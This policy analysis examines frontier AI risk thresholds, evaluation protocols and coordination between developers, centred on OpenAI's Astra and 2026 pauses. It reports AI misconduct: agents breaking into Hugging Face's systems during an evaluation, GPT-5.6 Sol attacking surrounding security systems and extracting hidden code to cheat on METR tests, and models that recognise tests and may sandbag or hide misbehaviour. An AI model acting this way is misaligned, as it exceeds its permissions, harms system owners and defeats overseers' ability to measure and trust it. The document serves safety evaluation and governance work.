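OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can attack many hardened critical systems unaided, with working attacks at every level of severity. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a high-level goal.

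Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so the company built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

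The definition requires "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system in the expert-led tests. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether the evidence was enough, and it chose the more cautious classification. Another developer with the same results and a product to launch might have asked for more examples before calling its model Critical.

OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical, but safeguards have to be in place during development as well as at release. OpenAI identified two dangers: criminals might use Astra for attacks, and Astra might take harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Agents running on another OpenAI model had recently done the latter when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*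 (2026), OpenAI gave both that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards throughout training. It paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and held back future versions' larger reinforcement learning runs for longer.

OpenAI then reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

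A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on other safeguards, including classifiers that look for misuse, stricter treatment of risky accounts and monitors that can stop the model in the middle of a task. It concluded that the safeguards together were sufficient, but did not publish a numerical threshold they had to meet.

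OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to extend these to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The company acknowledged that the restrictions would prevent some legitimate software repairs, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

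### What other developers' rules would have required of Astra

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so Astra's hacking ability alone would not have triggered any safeguard. If Astra was significantly more capable than the models covered by Anthropic's published risk analyses, the policy would have required a new analysis. A separate threshold covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and it might have applied if Anthropic's own staff relied heavily on Astra. Anthropic has gone beyond its policy, for example by withholding Mythos Preview. It also deals with some legal requirements in separate compliance documents.

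Google DeepMind has a cyber threshold, and a model that can break out of a hardened browser would very probably have reached it. The company would then have needed a safety case and adequate deployment safeguards before a general release. But for misuse risks, it requires deployment safeguards only when a model is made available outside the company. During development, Google DeepMind would have had to protect Astra's weights, while OpenAI's rules also required protection against misuse and harmful actions by the model. Google DeepMind can also skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers if its governance body accepts the remaining risk.

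Meta's decision would have depended largely on which tools already existed. The Frontier Model Forum said Meta looked for outcomes that people could not previously achieve, even with other frontier models. Anthropic's partners already had Mythos Preview, so Meta could have disputed how much Astra added. If Meta still found the risk critical and could not reduce it, it would have had to stop development. xAI's framework relied on numerical benchmarks and could have blocked a release, but it had no condition for halting development.

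OpenAI's two conditions are a concrete starting point for a shared cyber threshold, but the commentary on its framework described the Critical level as sounding extremely high. A coalition that adopted only that level would have no rule for models just below it, which OpenAI's High level now covers. Besides defining the threshold, the coalition would have to decide whether duties begin during development, a point on which Google DeepMind and OpenAI currently differ.

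### From an acceptable risk to a level

Most of these thresholds start from expert judgement about a capability. Specialists work out how an attack might happen and which steps are hardest for the attacker, then set the threshold at the point where a model would make those steps much easier. This method makes good use of what biologists and security researchers know, but it leaves unstated how much risk the specialists were willing to accept, so two panels may disagree without discovering why.

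A coalition could instead start with the risk it will accept and derive the capability threshold from that. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, discusses this approach. An OECD article with the same main title cites their example from aviation, where the US regulator allows no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely.

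The coalition would first have to define the harm. The UK government's risk register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage, while Anthropic's regulatory definition starts at more than 50 deaths. The same limit on yearly probability would be much stricter for the smaller event, because smaller events happen more often.

An example with invented figures shows the next step. Suppose that 20 groups a year attempt a catastrophic attack, and each has a 0.01% chance of success. The yearly risk without the model is then about 0.2%. The coalition will accept another 0.1 percentage point. If the model multiplies a group's chance of success by m, the added risk is approximately

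added risk = groups × share able to use the model × chance of success × (m − 1).

With no safeguards, all 20 groups can use the model, and the largest acceptable m is 1.5. If safeguards stop 90% of the groups from using it, only two can, and m can rise to 6. Other assumptions give very different limits:

| Groups a year | Share that safeguards stop | Largest acceptable m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 1.5 |
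| 20 | 80% | 3.5 |
| 20 | 90% | 6 |
| 100 | none | 1.1 |
| 100 | 90% | 2 |

Two developers could accept the same 0.1 point and agree about everything the model can do, yet reach opposite decisions. If the model multiplied the chance of success by 1.3, a developer that assumed there were 20 groups would release it without safeguards, and one that assumed there were 100 would not. Neither developer is likely to have good data on the number of groups. Intelligence services may have better estimates but be unable to publish them. A company that wanted to release its model could choose assumptions that allowed it to do so.

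The calculation also leaves out people who would not have tried without the model. If the model led 20 more groups to make an attempt, without improving anyone's chance of success, the yearly risk would rise by 0.2 percentage points, twice the budget.

Mistakes about safeguards can also greatly increase the risk. Suppose a developer releases a model with an m of 6, believing that its safeguards stop 90% of the groups, but they stop only half. Ten groups can then use the model, and the added risk is 0.5 points, five times what the coalition accepted. A limit of 6 should therefore apply only while the evidence for the safeguards holds up.

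Agreeing on an acceptable risk would therefore achieve little unless the coalition also agreed on the assumptions behind the calculation. One body could set the assumed number of groups and their chance of success for every developer, publish ranges where it could, and revise them as evidence arrived. Developers would still need experts to judge what test result corresponds to an m of 1.5. Participants in the discussion reported by the OECD considered translating between risk and capability a challenge in itself. The budget is more useful for checking an expert threshold than for replacing it, because experts who use it must state how many attackers they assume and how well they expect the safeguards to work.

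### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The example counted only marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This makes sense because, if a model provides only information people could find with a search engine, withholding the model prevents no attacks and deprives other users of its benefits.

Companies compare new models with different sets of existing tools. OpenAI's weapons threshold for novices compares a model with the tools available in 2021. The baseline for Anthropic's novel weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft compares its models with what is currently available, including models whose weights anyone can download. Suppose that novices would succeed at some dangerous task 1% of the time with 2021 tools, 2% with today's public models and 2.5% with a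 new model. Their success rate with the new model would be 2.5 times the rate with 2021 tools, but only 1.25 times the rate with today's public models.

With a current baseline, the total risk can grow without any release breaking the rule. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". In the earlier example, the yearly risk began at 0.2%. If each new model may add 0.1 percentage points to the existing risk, five releases can raise it to 0.7%. If each may instead multiply the existing risk by 1.5, five releases can raise it to about 1.5%. A single careless company can also raise the baseline for everyone, since its competitors can then release equally dangerous models and claim to have added almost no risk.

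That claim may be wrong even when the models are equally capable, because each release gives attackers another set of safeguards to try. Suppose five companies each release a model with an m of 6, behind safeguards that stop 90% of the 20 groups. Each model on its own would use up the 0.1-point budget. If the groups that get past one company's safeguards are no more likely than others to get past another's, about 41% of the groups will find at least one model they can use, and the added risk will be about 0.41 points. The real figure would probably be lower, because the same skilled groups may defeat several companies' safeguards. Even so, a risk budget that covered each model separately would not limit the total risk.

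A fixed baseline would prevent this drift, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that it could hold back careful developers while others went ahead with weaker safeguards. It would also become less realistic as the world changed for reasons unrelated to AI, for instance if laboratory equipment became much cheaper.

The Forum suggests a possible compromise in which developers commit to safeguards at least as strict as those now common in the industry, and share enough information for others to do the same. This could keep safeguards from getting weaker, though the models behind them would keep getting more dangerous. Anthropic's reporting rule could complement this. It requires the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead,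 the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. A coalition could likewise require every developer to publish two estimates of a model's added risk, one compared with current tools and one compared with the tools available in a fixed year. The second would show how much risk had built up since that year.

### Warnings from the Paris discussion

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together AI developers, safety experts, European officials and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds. Participants noted that developers had largely settled on the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously. The OECD reported that some participants warned against groupthink, because people prioritize different risks depending on their expertise,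 influence and values. They wanted developers to reassess the list regularly against a broad range of possible harms.

The similar columns in the table above are therefore weaker evidence than they look. METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs the same year. Most other companies wrote theirs after signing the Seoul commitments, when those examples were already available, so their agreement does not reflect independent judgements. The categories can also vary with a document's purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to address legal requirements in California and the European Union, also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

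Participants in Paris also warned against applying the same standard to every danger when the evidence is unequal. Cybercrime is an established problem, so a coalition could use records of past attacks to estimate how many groups attempt them and how often they succeed. The risks from autonomous AI are newer, and there is no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control, so any figure the coalition put into a risk budget would be close to a guess. If it required equally strong evidence in both areas before a threshold applied, it might act in time on cyberattacks but too late on loss of control.

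The coalition could set numerical limits for risks with a record of incidents. For other risks, it could start with lighter duties that apply earlier. Google DeepMind's "tracked capability levels", introduced in April 2026, work similarly. They are lower than its main thresholds, come with proportionate safeguards, and cover weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misalignment. When participants in Paris objected that AI was too new for aviation-style probabilities, others replied that the nuclear industry had also been new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

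## Agreeing on tests and disclosure before release

Two developers can adopt the same threshold and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models if they test the models differently. Suppose they agree not to release any model that completes a simulated cyberattack more than half the time. One developer gives its model good tools and lets each attempt run for as long as the model makes progress. The other cuts every attempt short, so its model scores below the threshold and it can release, while the first developer has to wait.

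A shared threshold therefore needs a shared test protocol, a written set of instructions for running and scoring the test. The closest so far is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The paper covers automated tests, in which software marks a model's answers. It leaves out tests of AI agents, tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Most release thresholds depend on these. The network will turn to agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

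### What a protocol has to settle

A protocol for release decisions has to settle at least seven things:

- The version of the model. Developers often keep training a model while others test it, and a later snapshot can be much stronger. The way a company runs the model also matters, since compressing the weights to save memory can weaken it.
- The tools the model may use, such as internet access, and the software that connects it to the test.
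- Whether safeguards are on or off. Evaluators need them off to find out what the model can do, and on to find out whether they work. For its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version. Anthropic wants safety tests to follow whole conversations as well as single requests, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.
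- The effort evaluators spend on drawing out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. They can improve the prompts, allow more reasoning or add helper software. METR found in 2024 that on some tasks elicitation made much more difference than the version of the model, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a paper on academic AI testing. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators tune their methods on one set of tasks and report results from another, so that they don't overfit to the test.
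- The number of runs and how to combine them. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so an average gives a very different impression from "any success".
- The scoring of cheating, for example when a model finds the answer key and copies it.
- The burden of proof. Either the developer must show that its model is below the threshold, or someone else must show that it is above. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which requires deeper testing if early tests "cannot rule out" a hazardous ability. That puts the burden on the developer. The review gave the same policy only 25% for outside vetting of its test protocols, because the company sought outside input only when it saw fit.

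### The test software and Astra's two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, depending on the software around it. The benchmark measures how well a model learns unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results from two harnesses, the programs that show a model the state of the game and pass back its moves. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With the standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, at the highest reasoning setting, and it scored 17.5% at a low setting. With the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

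OpenAI had already argued for this kind of harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Without those settings, the model had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI wants evaluators to test models with the settings its own products use. ARC Prize wants to compare different companies' models under the same minimal conditions, and it now publishes both kinds of result. Readers can easily mix them up. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that the lower figure came from the standard harness.

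Puzzle games are harmless, but testers would face the same choice of software in a hacking test. An attacker would use whichever software worked best, so the higher score is the one that matters for a release threshold. Astra's higher score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

A company looks for the harness that brings out a model's best when it wants to advertise the model, but would prefer a weak one when it wants to stay below a threshold. A protocol could require results from both a common harness and the best one that the developer or an outside evaluator can build, and apply the threshold to the higher score.

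### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

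| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

If the release threshold had been 24 hours, the model's estimate would have been below it under METR's usual rule and above it under either alternative. The usual rule also put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement was reasonable, but there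 was no reliable figure to which a purely numerical rule could have been applied.

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a flaw. Counting it as a failure can hide real ability, since a model that copies an answer might have been able to work it out. Counting it as a success credits the model with skills it didn't show. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different cheating rates from the same model.

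The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. A protocol could require this whenever the treatments put a model on different sides of the threshold, with the model counted as above the threshold until the rerun is finished.

### The number of runs and the decision rule

Chance affects the result even when everyone agrees on the method. In May 2026 AISI published new results for its simulated attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 runs, up from the 2 that Axios had reported in April, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, up from 3, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Suppose developers had agreed on a limit of 50%. GPT-5.5 seems to be below it and Mythos Preview above it, but the true success rates could be far from the observed ones. Statisticians often express this uncertainty with the Wilson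 interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5 and 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview. Both intervals include 50%, so neither result establishes whether the model's true success rate is above or below that level.

For a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, evaluators would need about 96 runs (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.10²). AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens a run in this experiment and thought models would probably do still better with more. At that limit, 96 runs would take 9.6 billion tokens, compared with one billion for ten runs.

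The parties also need a decision rule. They could allow release if the observed rate (the point estimate) is below the limit, or only if the upper end of the 95% interval is below it. The table below applies both rules to two imaginary models, a safe one with a true success rate of 30% and a dangerous one with a true rate of 60%.

| Rule | Runs | Successes allowed | Safe model held back | Dangerous model released |
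|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate below 50% | 10 | 4 | 15% of the time | 17% of the time |
| Upper bound below 50% | 10 | 1 | 85% | 0.2% |
| Point estimate below 50% | 96 | 47 | under 0.1% | 2% |
| Upper bound below 50% | 96 | 38 | 2% | under 0.1% |

With ten runs, the point-estimate rule allows the dangerous model to be released about one time in six. The resulting attacks harm people who had no part in the decision. The upper-bound rule almost never allows the dangerous model to be released, but it usually blocks the safe one. When that happens, the developer loses sales and its customers can't use the model, including people who would have used it to repair software.

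The upper-bound rule gives developers better incentives, because a developer with a safe model can greatly improve its chances of passing by paying for more runs. Under the point-estimate rule, a developer that suspects its model is over the limit is more likely to pass with fewer runs. It might also repeat the ten-run test until the model passed. In five tries, the dangerous model would pass at least once about 60% of the time. To prevent this, evaluators can preregister the test by writing down the number of runs and the method of analysis before they start. NAAIMES considers this best practice.

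Extra runs on one simulated network reduce uncertainty about the model's performance on that network, but evaluators would learn little from even 96 runs about how it would do on another. AISI had only two networks, both undefended, and the model started with access to them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US standards agency NIST, propose statistical models that estimate how difficult each test item is and how much different sources contribute to the variation in scores. But evaluators can't learn much about other networks from results on only two, whatever statistical method they use.

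### Models that recognise a test

These calculations also assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, frontier models can already tell the two apart very reliably, and some reason about how to respond. Such a model may deliberately do badly, or act more safely than it would with a real user. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, considers this awareness a side effect of a more general ability to reason about circumstances, so it may well grow as models improve.

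A pass can be much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe model passes 95% of the time and a dangerous model 10% of the time. The safe model is then 9.5 times as likely to pass. If the dangerous model recognises the test half the time, and always passes when it does, it passes 55% of the time overall, and the safe model is only 1.7 times as likely to pass. A failure would still be strong evidence of danger, because the dangerous model would be nine times as likely to fail. More runs wouldn't solve the problem, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves under test.

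*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists partial remedies for models recognising that they are being tested. Evaluators can make tests more like real use, and developers can keep information about tests out of the training data or try to suppress the awareness. Nobody can easily check whether these remedies have worked, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether the model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour.

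A safety case can combine test results with this kind of internal evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. For a model with strong hacking abilities, the main claim might be that a public release would not significantly help criminals attack companies. The developer could support it with three narrower claims: safeguards block most harmful requests, monitors catch most of the rest, and staff can withdraw access quickly. For each claim, it would set out the evidence and the assumptions, such as the model not recognising that it was being tested. Reviewers could then concentrate on the weakest assumption.

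In a safety case, the developer has to explain why a test score justifies a release. But the developer can choose favourable evidence, so the value of the case depends on others reading it critically. Brundage wants companies to structure their evidence so that the public can scrutinise it. He suggests that a model's safety case could be part of a larger one for the whole company, which would cover outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers.

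### Who should see what before release

Reviewers can challenge a safety case only if they can see the evidence behind it. Under the Seoul commitments, companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. They should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, works out what companies could disclose before training begins:

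- the expected start and end dates;
- the expected compute;
- a description of the training data, including any biological data;
- the expected capabilities, and whether they will approach a threshold;
- plans for monitoring the model during training;
- the location, ownership, power source and capacity of the computing cluster;
- security measures;
- the internal and external evaluators, their resources and the time they will have.

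Companies already have all this information, so Belfield expects the extra burden to be small. Early notice would give governments time to prepare and evaluators time to plan their work. Regulators could also check the figures against one another. Suppose a company reports a planned run of 5 × 10^25 operations on 100,000 chips over 100 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in that time, seven times the reported figure. There may be an innocent explanation, but the regulator would know to ask about the discrepancy.

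Belfield mainly distinguishes between the public and trusted actors. A coalition would also need separate terms for evaluators, who have to use the model itself, and for other developers, who are competitors. One possible division is:

| Audience | What it would see before release | What it would not see |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Protocol, model version, results with margins of error, summary of the safety case, names of the evaluators and time they had | Test questions, successful attack methods, security details |
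| Regulators | Full safety case, detailed results, training plans, security measures | Little, but they would keep trade secrets confidential |
| Evaluators | Model with and without safeguards, its reasoning, relevant training data, records of incidents | Anything the evaluation does not require |
| Other developers | Comparable results, warnings about new dangers | Unannounced release dates, costs, training methods |

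Protecting trade secrets is a serious reason not to publish training plans. Belfield accepts that publishing dates and compute could reveal a company's costs and likely release date, and that competitors might change their own plans to beat it. Disclosure could then intensify the race that a shared threshold is meant to restrain. Trade secrets are a weaker reason not to publish test results, because outsiders can compare two models without knowing how they were trained.

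Private exchanges between competitors may also raise antitrust concerns. Belfield thinks these should not arise when companies publish information or give it to a government. He suggests that competitors share only what is necessary, or go through a third party or a government process.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees them can train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements are particularly bad at protecting evaluators' privacy. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

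Too much detail can also help attackers. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes sorting findings from biological tests into those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts and those to keep private. Companies would share a finding more widely only when they were highly confident that doing so would not create a hazard. The Canadian AI Safety Institute also accepts withholding sensitive details, but in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* it asks evaluators to report their purpose, method, model configuration and uncertainty. The public could then learn that a model with its safeguards off succeeded in 40 of 96 attacks, without learning how it carried them out.

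A company might still withhold an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous. Independent evaluators can guard against this if they see the withheld material and are free to publish their conclusions. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access.

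Evaluators also need enough time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats time as one of three dimensions of access, alongside model access and information about the model. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside groups access to model snapshots, source code, training data and monitoring systems as their work requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that outside testing before release still depends on companies' goodwill and that testing periods can be short. Whoever runs the tests, the protocol should set a minimum period long enough for the required runs, any repeats after cheating and a review of the safety case.

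## Getting competing developers to commit

A developer can accept a threshold, run the agreed tests honestly, find that its model has failed them, and release the model anyway. A developer that holds its model back loses sales and perhaps its lead, and if a competitor then releases a similar model, the public still faces much the same danger. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a paper by Amanda Askell and others that calls this a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they cooperated but each believes it gains by defecting.

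### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B each have a model above an agreed threshold, and each must decide whether to hold or release it without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented and combine profit, reputation and any harm the company itself would suffer from an accident. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 8, 8 | 2, 7 |
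| A releases | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

If A is sure that B will hold, A does better by holding too (8 against 7). If A is sure that B will release, A does better by releasing (4 against 2). Usually A can only estimate the chance, q, that B will hold:

holding = 8q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 6q

releasing = 7q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 3q

A expects more from holding than from releasing when q, the probability it assigns to B holding, is above two-thirds. At 60%, A expects 5.6 from holding and 5.8 from releasing, so it releases, although both companies would prefer that both held. Credible information that raises q above two-thirds would be enough to make A hold, without a fine.

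Now suppose that the payoff from releasing alone is 9 instead of 7, perhaps because the first company to market keeps most of the customers. Releasing is then worth 4 + 5q, which is more than 2 + 6q at any possible value of q. Even if A is certain that B will hold, it gains 1 by releasing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better information can't solve it. A penalty of 3 on any release would solve it by cutting the payoff from releasing alone to 6 and from releasing together to 1, so A would do better by holding whatever B did. A penalty of 1.5 would be enough only if A thought B more likely than not to hold.

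Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the second game to describe the industry. Several developers have offered to slow down if others do, which fits the first game better. But these offers are weak evidence of which game the companies are in, because a company that intended to release alone would also want its rivals to believe that everyone would hold off on releasing.

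The example leaves out a good deal:

- There are more than two companies. If A has five rivals, each decides independently, and a release by any one of them does as much damage as a release by all, A needs to be about 92% confident in each of them to reach two-thirds overall. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, an agreement between the two could be worthwhile for a while.
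- Companies start from unequal positions. A developer with a six-month lead can hold a model for one month and still be first.
- Liability changes the payoffs. A 10% chance of having to pay damages worth 30 has the same average cost as a penalty of 3.
- Companies disagree about the risk itself. One that believes its model is harmless may prefer that everyone release, and no promise from a rival would persuade it to hold. Evidence about the model might.

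### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic originally pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, which came close to a promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

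The company gave competition as a main reason. In the new policy, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the careful ones could no longer contribute to safety research. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. This corresponds to a company in the example that expects its rival to release and so chooses 4 over 2.

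Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Competitors therefore never had a firm promise to rely on, though he conceded that it was easy to think they did.

Critics objected to what replaced the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and barriers to release, and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable. He still thought breaking a commitment openly was more honest than breaking it quietly. GovAI also preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own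 commitments.

The example shows how that could happen without bad faith. Suppose a rival had thought there was a 70% chance that Anthropic would hold. It would have expected 6.2 from holding and 6.1 from releasing, so it would have held. If the new policy lowered its estimate to 50%, it would expect 5 from holding and 5.5 from releasing, so it would release even though its own model and values hadn't changed.

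OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has an escape clause. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

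Such a clause can discourage a rival from releasing first. A rival that expects OpenAI to follow expects to get 4 instead of 7, and would do better to hold back if it trusts OpenAI to hold back too. But the clause also lets one careless company lower the standard for a careful one. OpenAI must still keep stronger safeguards than the rival, but that requires little if the rival has almost none. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions are met, and a company under commercial pressure may be quicker to decide that they are.

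### Developers that held alone

Despite these escape clauses, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back during 2026 while competitors went ahead. OpenAI said its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". It also shelved the planned public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Grande (2026) reported for Law360 that on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models that had fallen short of safety standards.

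Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident caused the training delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that he called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not obviously react badly to the delay.

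These decisions suggest that a company can gain more from holding back a release alone than the example assumes, at least when the hold is short or the company has just had a scare. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI's managers may have considered another failure much more damaging than they had before.

They also suggest a limit to what a company will give up on its own. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, but Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen over time. Amodei presented his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A competitor can't infer much about q for Anthropic's next model from a wait that Anthropic can end at any time. OpenAI complained of the same uncertainty,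 saying that it increasingly made major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

### Responses to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei had proposed a way out of this on 12 September 2026, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was shortening the time between generations of models by helping to build them, while safety research was not keeping up, and he cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such arrangements, sets out his three steps:

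1. Each developer admits independent evaluators with access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would need specified alignment certifications before further development or release. They could also limit training compute, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.
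3. Countries that are not democracies join, with inspections to verify that everyone complies.

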